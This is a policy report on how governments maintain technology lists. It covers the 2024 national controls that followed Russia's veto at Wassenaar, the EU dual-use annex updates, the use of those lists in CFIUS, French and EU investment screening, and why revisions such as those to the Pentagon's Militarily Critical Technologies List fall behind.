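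The Wassenaar Arrangement can still make some changes to its list, but it has not managed to add quantum computers or several kinds of chipmaking equipment. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) reports that members added controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal powders for 3D printing. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that they revised entries on lasers and cameras a year later, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater viewing systems that no longer had military significance.

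### The national lists of 2024

Several governments adopted the blocked controls separately. France was among the first, with an order of 2 February 2024 that covered quantum computers, the technologies they depend on, and equipment for making and testing advanced chips. EU law allows a member state to control items that are not on the common list if it does so for reasons of public security. Other governments followed over the next eight months. The table uses CSIS's dates.

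| Date in 2024 | Country | Main subjects of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors, 3D printing |
| 19 June | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 1 July | Italy | Quantum technologies, semiconductors |
| 6 September | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking, 3D printing |
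| 7 September | Netherlands | Advanced chipmaking equipment |
| 8 September | Japan | Quantum computing, semiconductors, electron microscopes |
| 3 October | Norway | "Critical goods and technologies" |

The American, Dutch and Japanese measures came within three days of one another, almost certainly not by coincidence. The three governments had discussed the controls inside the Wassenaar Arrangement, even though it could not adopt them. A blocked proposal can still become law if enough members adopt it nationally. SIPRI counts such discussions among the regime's remaining uses because they let experts work on a common text.

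Still, the French order came eight months before the Norwegian one, and in the meantime a buyer refused by France could try elsewhere. The EU had a further problem because most goods move freely between its members. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, warned that someone could send an item from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there.

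Companies disliked the differences between the lists. A Finnish employers' association complained that the stalemate had led to uncoordinated decisions, and an American business group in Brussels said that smaller firms struggled with conflicting national rules. VDMA, which represents German and European machine builders, wanted Wassenaar members to carry out the proposals they had discussed even if Russia vetoed them. Exporters that already need a licence have good reason to want their competitors to need one too.

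CSIS gives good reasons to doubt that a new regime without Russia is the answer. Many national laws refer to the Wassenaar list, and places outside the Arrangement, such as Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, also follow it. India and Turkey belong to the Arrangement and might not join a smaller group. European governments also worry that China would see a new regime as directed against it. The parallel lists avoid the diplomatic argument, but no secretariat keeps them consistent.

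### How the EU changes its list

The EU lists the dual-use items it controls in Annex I of a 2021 regulation. Amending the regulation itself would require member governments and the European Parliament to negotiate a new law, but they let the Commission update the annex alone through a delegated act. Either the Parliament or the Council, which represents the governments, can stop the act from taking effect, but neither can rewrite it.

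For years the Commission used this power to copy what the regimes had agreed. The 2025 update, Delegated Regulation 2025/2003, went beyond those agreements. The Commission adopted it on 8 September 2025, and neither institution objected within two months. The European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* dates its publication to 14 November, and the new list applied from the next day. The list included quantum computers, electronics that operate at extremely low temperatures, chipmaking equipment and metal 3D printers, most of which the American rule already covered.

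In the EU list, the items that no regime had adopted have a 5 as the third character of their codes. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives the example of quantum computers, which are 4A506 in the EU and 4A906 in the United States. An exporter can see from the code that a supplier in some other Wassenaar countries may not face the same control.

The Commission's legal argument was slightly strained. The regulation lets it change the annex in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of the regimes. The Commission treated the controls that member states had accepted at Wassenaar as binding on them, although a proposal that Russia had vetoed arguably created no commitment. The governments supported these controls and several had already adopted them, so none had much reason to dispute the reasoning.

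A single EU-wide list closed the loophole Dombrovskis had described, but only 21 months after the French order. It also made the national lists partly redundant. The Netherlands, for example, published changes to its own rules on 24 November and backdated them to the day the EU list took effect.

In September 2026 the Commission updated the annex again to cover more chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The update again relied partly on commitments that EU states had accepted at Wassenaar. The Commission first updated the list this way to get around a particular veto, and is now starting to do so every year. Britain has to change its list separately, and published its latest proposals in October in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's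 *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026).

### Acting alone or waiting for others

A government that controls a technology alone can act within days, but buyers may go to another country. Whether they do depends mostly on who else makes the product. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a rival country cannot make a certain machine and buys 100 a year, 40 from American firms and 60 from firms in two U.S. allies. If the United States stops selling, the allied firms can supply 20 more a year, so the rival can still buy 80.

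In the first year after an American control, the rival gets 80 machines instead of 100, and from the second year it gets all 100 again. If the allies join after three years, the American control will have kept 20 more machines from the rival than waiting for the allies would have, and cost American firms 120 sales. Keeping 20 machines from some weapons programmes might be worth that loss, but the sales would mostly go to foreign competitors, who could spend the money on developing better machines.

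The answer changes if American firms are the only suppliers. An American control then stops all 100 machines at once, and each year of negotiation lets another 100 through. It can therefore make sense to act quickly on advanced AI chips, which are mostly designed by American firms, and more slowly on chipmaking equipment, which China can also buy from Dutch and Japanese firms. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security put its rule on remote access to advanced AI chips into force on the day it was published, then gave the public 60 days to comment.

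BIS has a formal test for foreign availability. A product counts as available if a country can get it from outside the United States in sufficient quantity and at comparable quality. The quantity only has to meet the country's military needs, so a supply too small for its industry may still be enough. The president can keep a control even when a product passes the test. Gonzalez and Koren advise setting thresholds above what foreign suppliers offer.

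Dry etching, a way of cutting microscopic patterns into silicon, shows how the test works. In 2015 BIS officials visited a Chinese company whose machines met the description in the American control entry, and then a factory that was using one. They concluded that the control no longer kept such machines from China, and BIS lifted the national security controls on them. In 2023 it controlled a newer kind of etching machine, which can work with atomic precision and which only Wassenaar countries sold. This boundary was better placed, but BIS may need to move it again, because controls give buyers who cannot rely on American machines a reason to fund local makers, whose products can eventually make the controls ineffective.

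*Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) argues that the United States must rally its partners to keep such equipment from China. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, proposes working with partner states to apply American restrictions to their exports as well. SIPRI reports that American observers doubt this would succeed unless the United States returned to serious negotiations. Allies that lose sales because of an American policy will want some say in where the threshold for control is set.

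Unilateral controls also encourage other countries to adopt their own. SIPRI points out that China has expanded its controls since 2023, particularly on critical minerals, partly in response to American restrictions. The regimes' lists apply in principle to every destination and are based on shared security reasons. If countries instead use controls to bargain in trade disputes, other governments will find it harder to believe that a proposed entry is really about security.

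The parallel lists of 2024 were a reasonable compromise. Governments drafted the entries together and then adopted them without waiting for Russia, so most of the main suppliers introduced controls within a year. This worked because officials kept meeting to compare drafts, but in March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced its contact with foreign governments. The department can still issue a rule quickly, but its officials will know less about whether other governments are prepared to adopt similar controls.

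## Using lists to decide which foreign investments are reviewed

A foreign company that cannot get a licence to import a controlled machine may try to buy a stake in the machine's maker instead. A shareholder with a seat on the board can find out what the company plans to develop, influence those plans and press for production to move abroad. Export controls cover only part of this, so many governments also review foreign investments. They need a rule for which deals investors must report before completing them. The United States bases most of its rule on its export control lists. France names technologies in a ministerial order, and the EU names them in the annexes of a law.

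### Borrowing the export lists

Before 2018, investors told CFIUS, the American committee on foreign investment, about a deal only if they chose to. That year's Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act introduced mandatory filings, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains. An investor must now file before taking certain stakes in an American business that works on a "critical technology", if exporting that technology to the investor would require government permission.

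The definition of critical technologies in the federal regulations consists of six references to other lists:

- weapons and defence services on the United States Munitions List
- items on the Commerce Control List that the United States controls under a multilateral regime, or for reasons of regional stability or secret listening
- specially designed nuclear equipment, software and know-how
- nuclear facilities and materials
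- certain dangerous pathogens and toxins
- emerging and foundational technologies controlled under Section 1758

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) does not have to keep its own technology list, because it can use the Commerce Control List maintained by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). When BIS adds an item to that list for certain reasons, including regional stability, the companies that make it become critical-technology companies without any further decision. AI chips and quantum computers both count as critical technologies, because BIS controls them partly for regional stability.

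Items that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons do not count as critical technologies. Otherwise, a foreign investor might have to report a stake in any company that assembled ordinary laptops.

Congress meant Section 1758 to keep the definition up to date. U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* limits the search to technologies that the definition's other five references do not already cover. In practice, Section 1758 seems to have added almost nothing that those references would have missed. All 46 multilateral controls in the BIS tally are backed by a regime, so they would count anyway. The only unilateral control, on software for analysing satellite images, would also have counted, because the reason for it is regional stability, according to Linklaters' *"Emerging and Foundational Technologies" Update*, a law firm's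 list of new controls that can trigger filings. Linklaters also says Section 1758 has sometimes filled gaps in the regimes or sped up a control, so it may have brought some companies under the filing rules sooner.

A technology also stops being a reason to file for investment review when the control on it expires, as happened with the satellite software in January 2023.

The original filing rule also used a list of industries. It applied to critical technologies for use in 27 industries, identified by government statistical codes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Foreign Investment Declaration for Critical Technologies to Be Based on Export Licensing*. In 2020 the Treasury Department, which chairs the committee, replaced the industry list with the current test of whether an export would need permission, as Kelley Drye's *New Export Control Test for CFIUS Mandatory Critical Technology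 Filings* describes. This removed one list that could go out of date, but in August 2026 eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* still included an example in which an investor does not have to file because the product was not made for one of the listed industries.

The current test considers the investor's nationality as well as the technology. If a product needs a licence for one country but not for another, an investor based in the second country would normally not have to file, but must do so if someone from the first country holds 25% of the investor's voting shares. Most exceptions to export licensing do not remove the duty to file, so a company may be free to ship its product to a country without applying for a licence, while an investor from that country still has to report a stake in the company.

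### A stake in a chip-design company

The timing of a control can decide whether an investor has to file. Suppose a Chinese fund agrees to buy 10% of a small Californian company and take a seat on its board. The company's only product is software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. BIS announced a control on such software in August 2022 that took effect on 14 October. Suppose also that no other control covers the software, and that the company does not run critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data, either of which could give the committee a separate reason to review the deal.

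| Agreement signed | Deal completed | Does the fund have to file? | Can CFIUS review the deal anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2022 | 1 August 2022 | No | Probably not, because the stake does not give control |
| 1 September 2022 | 1 December 2022 | No | Probably |
| 1 November 2022 | 15 January 2023 | Yes, by 16 December 2022 | Yes |

In June the software is not a critical technology, which removes the duty to file and probably also prevents CFIUS from reviewing the deal. CFIUS can review a minority stake only if the company has critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive data. If the fund had bought the whole company, CFIUS could have reviewed the purchase whatever the software was.

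The regulations use the date of the binding agreement to determine whether the parties to the September deal had to file. The eCFR includes a similar example, in which a product joins a control list after the parties sign but before they complete the deal. Those parties do not have to file, although the committee may still have jurisdiction. This rule keeps companies from becoming subject to a new filing requirement halfway through a sale, but it also gave anyone who read the August announcement two months to sign without having to file.

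By November, the fund has to file at least 30 days before completing its investment. The same would be true if it had bought its stake in June and later negotiated additional rights, such as access to unpublished technical information. A new control does not apply to stakes that foreign investors already own, but it can apply the next time those investors' rights change.

### Deals that nobody has to report

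CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business, whether or not the business's technology is on a list. Many investors file voluntarily, because the committee rarely reopens a deal it has cleared. If they do not file, the committee can still review the deal, even after completion. In 2017, for example, the Chinese company ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a video app that it later merged into TikTok, without notifying the committee. The committee opened a review in 2019, and in 2020 the president ordered ByteDance to sell its American business. No export control list would have covered that deal, because the concern was users' data and the app's influence.

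The committee accepted 207 full notices and 140 short declarations in 2025, according to *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report to Congress*, a summary by the law firm Cozen O'Connor. It reviewed 166 transactions involving American critical-technology companies, though some deals may be counted twice. Most of the leading investors came from allied countries such as Japan, France and Israel, and only eight of the transactions had a Chinese investor. The rules may be deterring Chinese buyers. But the low number also means that the committee mainly checks investors from friendly countries when it reviews critical technology, because many controlled items need a licence even for allies.

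The call-in power involves far fewer companies, but it is useful only if officials find out about a deal themselves, whereas a filing duty makes the investor report it. MyChesCo's *CFIUS Handles 347 Filings as Foreign Deal Scrutiny Stays High*, a news report on the same figures, describes how officials identified thousands of deals that the parties might have reported but had not. They investigated 90, opened formal inquiries into 62 and requested a filing in nine. Most of the others were probably harmless or outside the committee's powers. But officials had to pick the 90 from thousands, often relying on little more than press reports and commercial databases, and they could easily have missed a small investment in an obscure laboratory.

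Slow progress at BIS also worried people whose main interest was foreign investment, because until BIS controlled a technology, foreigners could buy stakes in it without telling anyone. The commission that criticised the agency's work on Section 1758 in 2021 called its report "Unfinished Business: Export Control and Foreign Investment Reforms". According to Torres Trade Law, ten Republican senators wrote to the commerce secretary later that year. A separate programme covers American investment in foreign technology companies, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) proposes new rules for it.

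### The French list and its test of purpose

France relies less on export controls. According to the *Lignes directrices relatives au contrôle des investissements étrangers en France*, the official 2025 guidelines of the French treasury (Direction générale du Trésor), a deal needs the economy minister's approval if the investor is foreign, the deal counts as an investment, and the French business carries out a sensitive activity.

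France's broad definition of a foreign investor includes companies from other EU countries and French citizens whose tax residence is abroad. A French holding company also counts if a Luxembourg fund controls it, even when a French firm manages the fund. All of these investors need approval to take control of a sensitive business. Investors from outside the EU and associated countries also need approval to pass 25% of the voting rights in one.

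For French companies listed on a regulated European stock market, the review threshold for non-EU investors is 10%, and the procedure is faster. The investor notifies the treasury, and the minister has ten working days to ask for a full application. If the minister does nothing, the deal can go ahead. The 2025 guidelines excluded French companies whose shares traded only outside the EU, so a laboratory listed in Paris had more protection than an identical one listed in New York. A 2026 decree changed the treatment of companies listed outside the EU. The gap came from the definition of an investment, so revising the technology list could not have closed it.

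Article R.151-3 of France's monetary and financial code lists the sensitive activities. Some are sensitive by nature, such as making weapons, providing encryption, handling defence secrets and running gambling other than casinos. Others count only if they are essential to something the country needs, such as energy, water, public health, food security or the news. To decide this, officials look at who the customers are, how specialised the product is and whether anyone else could supply it.

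The article also covers research and development on "critical technologies", which the minister lists in an order of 31 December 2019. The order now names ten:

- cybersecurity
- artificial intelligence
- robotics
- additive manufacturing (3D printing)
- semiconductors
- quantum technologies
- energy storage
- biotechnologies
- technologies for producing low-carbon energy
- photonics, the use of light to carry information or make measurements

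The order originally named seven technologies. The minister added biotechnologies in April 2020, in the first months of the pandemic, and renewable energy in 2021. In December 2023 the minister added photonics and widened renewable energy to low-carbon energy, which can include nuclear power. The first addition took four months, compared with the 27 months that BIS needed to control peptide synthesizers. An entry such as "photonics" needs no threshold and no agreement with other countries.

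Such broad headings would cover a lot of harmless work, so under the article, research on a listed technology counts only if someone intends to use the results in one of the other sensitive activities. The rules would therefore cover a company developing light sensors for military drones, but not one developing them for games consoles.

But the same sensor could often do both jobs, and the treasury interprets the condition in its own favour. The article refers to research "intended" for a sensitive activity, while the guidelines include research that might be intended for one. They target research done before a company has begun industrial production, and base the decision on possible future applications. An official could imagine such an application for most advanced sensors. The condition still protects companies whose work has no plausible connection with security, but it protects them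 less than the article's wording suggests.

A company may not know whether its activity counts as sensitive. The government's list of operators of vital importance is a defence secret, and officials cannot confirm whether a particular customer is on it. A subcontractor several steps down a supply chain may not know where its product ends up. A firm with low turnover can also be sensitive, since it may supply something essential to a few critical customers. The treasury advises anyone in doubt to apply for approval or to ask for a ruling on the activity beforehand.

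Many investors seem to follow this advice. The treasury received 392 filings in 2024, up from 309 the year before, and authorised 182 investments. It attached conditions to 54% of them, compared with 9% of the investments that EU governments as a whole formally screened. French officials may be stricter than most, but they also set aside many filings that fall outside the rules, which leaves a higher share of serious cases among those they decide.

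France also borrows partly from the EU's export control list. The article covers any work on a short list of the most sensitive dual-use items, but for the thousands of other items it covers only research intended for a sensitive activity. Borrowing a list can also lead to drafting errors. One paragraph cites the current EU regulation on dual-use items, of May 2021, while another still refers to "the aforementioned" regulation of May 2009, which the 2021 one replaced and which the article no longer mentions anywhere else. Someone evidently updated one reference and forgot the other, though lawyers can still work out what the article means.

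### What the EU regulation fixes and what it leaves open

The European Union's regulation on foreign investment will require France to widen its rules by January 2028. Foreign investors will need prior approval to invest in any company that develops, produces or sells an item on the EU's dual-use list, whatever the item is for. They will also need it for companies that produce or research semiconductor or quantum technologies, and for those that develop certain kinds of AI. Other categories that require approval include arms, strategic raw materials, critical infrastructure, some financial institutions and voting systems. Newly built facilities are exempt.

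Annex I defines the three technologies, mostly in broad terms. Its quantum entry covers "any technology or know-how related to" quantum computing, communications or sensing. The semiconductor entry ranges from chip design to the machines, chemicals and rare gases that factories use, so a supplier of specialised gas may fall into the same category as a designer of processors. The AI entry is narrower and covers work connected with some general-purpose models. Only the AI entry uses a measured threshold, which it takes from another EU law.

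Annex III lists nine more areas, including biotechnologies, energy, robotics and advanced materials. It is largely the European Commission's 2023 priority list. The drafters moved semiconductors, quantum and AI to Annex I, kept the other seven areas and added undersea cables and aerospace. The list had no legal effect in 2023, and its effect is still weak now that it is part of a law. An investor does not have to file just because a company works in an Annex III area. The annex matters only when a government is already examining a deal. Officials then have to consider whether the investment could affect the supply of these technologies.

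Suppose an American company wants to buy a Danish laboratory that develops gene-editing techniques. The regulation does not require Denmark to review the purchase, because genetic modification appears only in Annex III. Denmark may choose to cover such deals, as France does, and it would then have to take the annex into account.

Of the two annexes, only Annex I triggers filings, and the Commission cannot update it quickly because adding or removing a technology requires new legislation. Article 27 lets the Commission change Annex III more quickly, through a delegated act, citing advances in a technology or the risk that it might leak abroad, among other reasons. The article gives it similar powers over the annexes on EU projects and critical medicines. The Commission has to evaluate the compulsory categories, but not until January 2031.

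The reason is probably political as well as legal. EU treaties allow the Commission to change only the less essential parts of a law, and the rules on which companies need government approval to sell shares are an important part. Governments also guard their responsibility for national security. Mondaq's *A Further Step Towards EU Coordinated Foreign Direct Investment Screening*, a commentary on the final negotiations, describes the agreed text as closer to the position of the Council, which represents those governments, than to the Parliament's.

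One quicker way to extend the compulsory rules is to add products to the dual-use list, which the regulation uses and the Commission updates by delegated act. Biotechnology is not in Annex I, but a company that makes or sells automated peptide synthesizers will still need approval for a foreign investor, because the Commission added those machines to the dual-use list in 2025. This works only for products that can be described precisely enough for export control, so it would not cover a laboratory that has a promising idea but no product.

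For other deals, the regulation relies on call-in powers. If a deal did not need prior approval, governments must be able to review it for at least 15 months after completion, and may extend this period to as much as five years. If a deal needed approval but nobody reported it in time, the period is at least two years. Other member states and the Commission can also raise concerns about a deal that the host country has not notified to them. The host country must consider their comments and explain any decision not to act, but it makes the final decision.

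The power to call in deals applies only to investments "falling within the scope" of the country's own screening law. If that law covers only the compulsory categories, nearly every deal within its scope will already need approval, leaving little to call in. The power is therefore a backstop only in countries whose laws cover more than the regulation requires.

### One company under three systems

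Brain-computer interfaces, which let people control machines with signals from the brain, show how much the choice of system matters. They were among the 14 categories that BIS considered in 2018, and Linklaters notes that the agency later asked for comments on controlling them, but they are not among its Section 1758 controls. Suppose a fund from outside the EU and the United States buys 30% of a start-up that makes these devices and gets a board seat but not control.

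In the United States, the fund would not have to file unless the product contained some other controlled technology. CFIUS could review the deal if the start-up held sensitive health data on enough people, but otherwise it might not be able to. In France, no heading in the ministerial order names the devices, but the software that interprets brain signals could count as artificial intelligence, and an artificial arm that responds to them could count as robotics. Officials would then ask whether the research might serve defence or public health. The fund's lawyers would probably advise it to file. Under the EU minimum, the software would count only if the start-up's work involved one of the general-purpose models in Annex I. Otherwise, a review would depend on national law.

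The American system inherits the delays of export control, along with judgements that officials made for a different purpose. BIS may leave a technology uncontrolled because nobody can find a good threshold, or because foreign firms already sell it. Neither is a good reason to ignore who owns an American company. BIS lifted its national security controls on dry etching machines because Chinese firms could make them. Under today's definition, that decision would also remove a reason to report a foreign stake in an American maker, even if the maker was working on something much better. The benefit of relying on export controls is that investors can check a published list to see whether the rule applies.

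In France, the minister can add a heading within months, so a missing technology can be covered fairly quickly. "Artificial intelligence" has been in the order since 2019, but the systems it covers have changed greatly since then, and the order does not specify which ones matter now. Officials decide that case by case. This lets them respond to new technology without an amendment, but companies cannot see how the officials' views have changed. The minister has added to the list several times but has not removed any of the original seven headings, and because the headings are broad and have no thresholds, there is no obvious point at which to remove one.

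The EU has the most rigid list. Its semiconductor and quantum entries should stay usable for years because their wording is broad enough to cover, for example, new kinds of quantum computer. But if an important technology emerges outside the three fields, the law may not require anyone to report investments in it for a long time, and the call-in period may be too short to make up for this. In a country that allows only the minimum 15 months, an investor who completes a purchase in January 2029 will be safe from call-in by the end of April 2030, nine months before the Commission has to report on whether the compulsory categories need changing.

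## Revising a list, and why revisions come late

The EU's list of technologies for compulsory investment screening will be hard to revise because any change needs a new law. The Pentagon could rewrite any part of its Militarily Critical Technologies List at any time, but much of that list still fell ten years behind.

### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

The Pentagon started the programme in 1980 to help export officials decide what to control. It hired the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the government, to maintain the list. The list had 20 sections, from aeronautics to weapons effects. For each, a working group of experts from government, industry and universities had to agree on which technologies were militarily critical and at what level of performance. Twenty Pentagon offices then checked the drafts. A companion list covered technologies that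 were still in development.

GAO, the congressional auditor, studied both lists between October 2005 and June 2006. Its auditors interviewed officials at 19 of the 20 reviewing offices and the working-group chairs responsible for ten sections. They examined the last five updates in detail and compared ten years of updates with the programme's goal of revising every section at least once every four years.

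Nine of the 20 sections dated from 1996, including those on electronics and information systems. The biomedical technology section did not exist yet. The chair of the electronics group acknowledged that some microprocessors were still classed as critical on the list after the Commerce Department had stopped controlling them.

The reviewing offices were unlikely to catch such errors. Eight reviewers told GAO that they lacked the expertise to judge whether a draft was complete or accurate, and five received the drafts but never commented. Nobody told the reviewers what had changed since the previous version. The programme assumed that an office agreed if the office did not reply within 30 days. Programme officials thought the process was working well because they seldom received comments.

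Export officials at the Pentagon and the Commerce Department did not use the list to decide on licences or propose new controls, because they found it too broad and too old. The Air Force had told its staff in 1996 not to rely on it, except as a kind of dictionary. Age cannot fully explain this, since the list was last completely updated that same year. GAO had already reported complaints that the list lacked detail in 1982, two years after the programme began. Licensing officers might therefore have ignored even a current list, because they had to decide about particular machines and the list described technologies in general terms.

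The Pentagon then tried to fix the list. It raised the budget from $2 million a year to $4 million, which officials told GAO was enough, and in October 2008 it ordered updates every two years instead of every four. The working groups updated 15 sections in 2009, compared with four in the 2005 fiscal year and one the year before. But in 2011 the Pentagon stopped the updates, disbanded the groups, and cut the budget to about $1.5 million. It took the public version of the list off the internet and added a warning to the restricted version against basing decisions on it.

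The second audit, GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013), drew on laws, Pentagon documents and interviews with officials from eight federal programmes that protect critical technologies. By then, no section met the two-year rule. The working groups had revised four sections after 2009, but users never received the new versions.

Export officials said they did not miss the list. The Pentagon office that advises on licences had about 50 engineers, who regularly talked to companies, researchers and the armed forces. They considered this network more current than any publication could be. An official from the list programme objected that people in an informal network leave no record of why they judged a technology critical, and may not judge the next one by the same criteria. The objection is reasonable, although the working groups had also struggled to be consistent. GAO found in 2006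 that some groups left each member to interpret "militarily critical".

Other users did miss the updates. Investigators of industrial espionage had used the list's categories to describe what foreign agents were trying to obtain, and they now planned to write their own reference. Officials who protect weapons from tampering also used the list, but complained that some entries were out of date by publication. They also wanted more exact performance figures, but adding those would have required classifying the list, making it useless to most companies.

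A 2018 defence act requires the Pentagon to keep a list of the weapons programmes, technologies, manufacturing capabilities and research areas that preserve American advantages. According to GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies*, the department began a new process to replace its earlier lists in February 2020. Some in the military had found those lists too broad, and officials expected the new process to identify which parts of a programme or technology needed protection. In January 2021 the Pentagon told its offices to pass the first list on to other agencies, and it planned to do the same every year. In November 2024 it was still working out how to measure whether the protection worked.

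### How long revisions take

More recent lists have not fallen ten years behind, but several revisions have taken two years or more.

| List | Start | End | Time taken | Promised or usual interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militarily Critical Technologies List, nine sections | Update of 1996 | No new update by April 2006 | About 10 years | 4 years |
| CET list | Edition of 12 February 2024 | Edition of August 2026 | 30 months | 2 years at most |
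| EU investment rules | Proposal of January 2024 | Rules apply from 17 January 2028 | 4 years | None |
| EU dual-use list, 2025 | White paper of 24 January 2024 | In force on 15 November 2025 | Almost 22 months | 1 year |
| EU dual-use list, 2026 | Announcement of 14 September 2026 | In force on 20 November 2026 | About 2 months | 1 year |
| British control lists, 2026 | Regulations laid before Parliament on 3 November 2026 | Due in force on 1 December 2026 | 4 weeks | None |

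The rows measure different things. The last two cover only the final legal steps, after officials had written the text. None of the rows includes the time before anyone proposed a change, which was probably the longest part of the delay for quantum computers.

The National Science and Technology Council was supposed to update the CET list at least every two years. The second and third editions met this target, appearing after 16 and 24 months. The White House announced the third on 12 February in *Updated Critical and Emerging Technologies List* (2024). The fourth appeared in August 2026 as part of a wider strategy, which Graham (2026) reported on 17 August in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*. A new administration had taken office in between and wanted its own strategy, which may explain the delay better than any difficulty with the technologies.

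The two slow European revisions both go back to January 2024. The investment rules were part of a package on economic security, according to *EU enacts new framework for screening foreign direct investments* (2026), a summary by the law firm Eubelius. Negotiators from the European Parliament and the Council began joint talks only in June 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026). A European election in June 2024 probably accounts for some of the delay. Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026) dates Parliament's approval to 19 May 2026 and the Council's to 8 June. The member states have until January 2028 to adapt their own laws. The four years consist of roughly 17 months to prepare for the talks, 12 to reach and adopt an agreement, and 19 to prepare to apply it.

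The timing of the dual-use list was quite different. According to the European Studies Unit's dates, the legal procedure took 68 days, from the Commission's adoption of the text to its entry into force. About 90% of the time between the white paper and the list's entry into force had passed before that procedure began.

### Where the time goes

A lack of consensus caused most of the delay to the EU's 2025 dual-use list. Helder's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* discusses a white paper on ways around Russia's veto at Wassenaar. Much of the wording was soon in national laws, but the EU still lacked a procedure that its governments would accept for items no international regime had adopted.

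Drafting and consultation can take just as long without a veto. The American control on peptide synthesizers took 27 months, 20 of them after BIS had proposed a rule. BIS may have spent some of that time persuading partner countries, but it also had to decide which machines were powerful enough to control. Long lists are also harder to revise, because an entry may depend on definitions that other entries use. The official text of the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025) runs to 251 pages, so even a small change of wording needs careful checking.

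The Pentagon's list shows how a shortage of technical staff delays revisions. Its more than 500 data sheets each described a technology and the performance at which it became critical. To update them all every two years, the programme had to revise at least 250 a year, or about five a week. Even if it paid for nothing else, its $4 million budget allowed at most $16,000 for each revision, and about $6,000 after the budget was cut. The surge of updates in 2009 suggests that money was a large part of the problem, although the new instruction and closer attention from senior officials probably helped too.

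Reliance on volunteer experts was another weakness. Working-group chairs told GAO that some experts took part only informally or were too busy to take part at all. When the programme later asked users what they needed from a new online version, they did not respond. This is unsurprising, because neither engineers nor their employers gained anything from a week spent correcting a data sheet. Companies have a much stronger reason to comment on a legal control, because a licence requirement can cost them sales. Officials who rely on volunteers may therefore receive too few comments on a list without legal effect and mostly objections to one that restricts trade.

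Officials have the least incentive to delete entries. Nobody at the Pentagon lost anything when ordinary microprocessors stayed on its list. An obsolete entry on a control list does have a cost, but exporters bear it, while an official who removes the entry may have to explain the decision to Congress if the item later turns up in a foreign missile. Deletions therefore tend to need pressure from above. According to the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), BIS simplified controls on drone exports to allies with strict export rules of their own in January 2026, after the president ordered it to. The president wanted to help American drone makers, and there may be no such pressure for a less fashionable product.

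A government that wants faster revisions first has to find out whether the delay comes from the voting rule, as with Russia's veto, or from a shortage of engineers, as with the Pentagon's outdated data sheets. Solving one of these problems would not have solved the other.

### Reasons to be slow

Some delay is useful for lists with legal effect, because exporters have to check the codes in their product databases again whenever the list changes. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a company that sells trade software, warns that each new entry brings a licensing requirement and that changed parameters can affect the use of existing licences. If a list changed every month, a manufacturer with thousands of parts would have to repeat the check each time. A machine that needed no export licence when the customer ordered it might need one by the time it was ready.

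But an outdated list also creates uncertainty for companies. The European Commission (2025) argued for "prompt updates" partly because exporters and licensing authorities need a clear reference, and also cited competitiveness. While the EU list lacked an entry for quantum computers, exporters had to follow several national lists. A yearly update at a predictable time suits companies better than constant changes or a long wait.

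Delay also gives officials time to find out whether foreign companies already sell the same thing. American satellites are an example of what can happen otherwise. In 1998, after allegations that American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, Congress ordered that commercial communications satellites be moved to the weapons list, which has stricter rules than those for dual-use items. The change took effect in March 1999. European companies also made such satellites, and one began to offer a model without American parts, which it could launch on Chinese rockets.

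Experts disagree about how many sales American companies lost because of this control and how many they would have lost anyway, but the control was hard to undo. Congress did not let most commercial satellites return to the dual-use list until January 2013, and the new rules took effect in 2014, 15 years after the original change. The Pentagon's review of the risks of moving some satellite parts to the dual-use list also led to the only update to its own list in 2012, in the section on space systems.

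Haste can also harm the people a control is supposed to protect, as security researchers found when the Wassenaar states agreed on the entry for intrusion software. More generally, NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), from a US commission on AI and national security, described how foreign efforts to acquire American technology were growing and the American lead was shrinking, but controls could damage the free commerce and open research the country also depended on.

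The Militarily Critical Technologies List should have been kept more current. It had no legal effect, so exporters did not need time to prepare for a new edition, and a wrong entry would have been easy to correct. The CET list also has no legal effect, and its errors are just as easy to correct. Frequent revision causes the least disruption for priority lists, but there is also less pressure to revise them because few people depend on them.

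### The National Academies' argument against lists

If lists are usually late, a government could try to rely on them less. *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022), by an expert committee of the National Academies, recommends this for the United States. The Academies advise the government on science.

The committee argued that lists had suited an earlier period, when the United States had a large lead, federal laboratories and government-funded universities produced many of the important technologies, and each technology had a fairly clear purpose. Now private companies do much of the early work in fields such as AI and synthetic biology, and other countries have enough good researchers to develop similar products themselves. The committee therefore thought restrictions alone were unlikely to keep many technologies from competitors.

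Its most distinctive argument concerns platforms, the shared systems on which people build other products. Its examples include operating systems, mobile networks, genome editing and chipmaking technologies. Restricting a platform affects everything that depends on it, including products that help the American armed forces. Because one technology can have so many uses, officials who try to name the dangerous part may list a very broad area, and the controls then slow American research as well.

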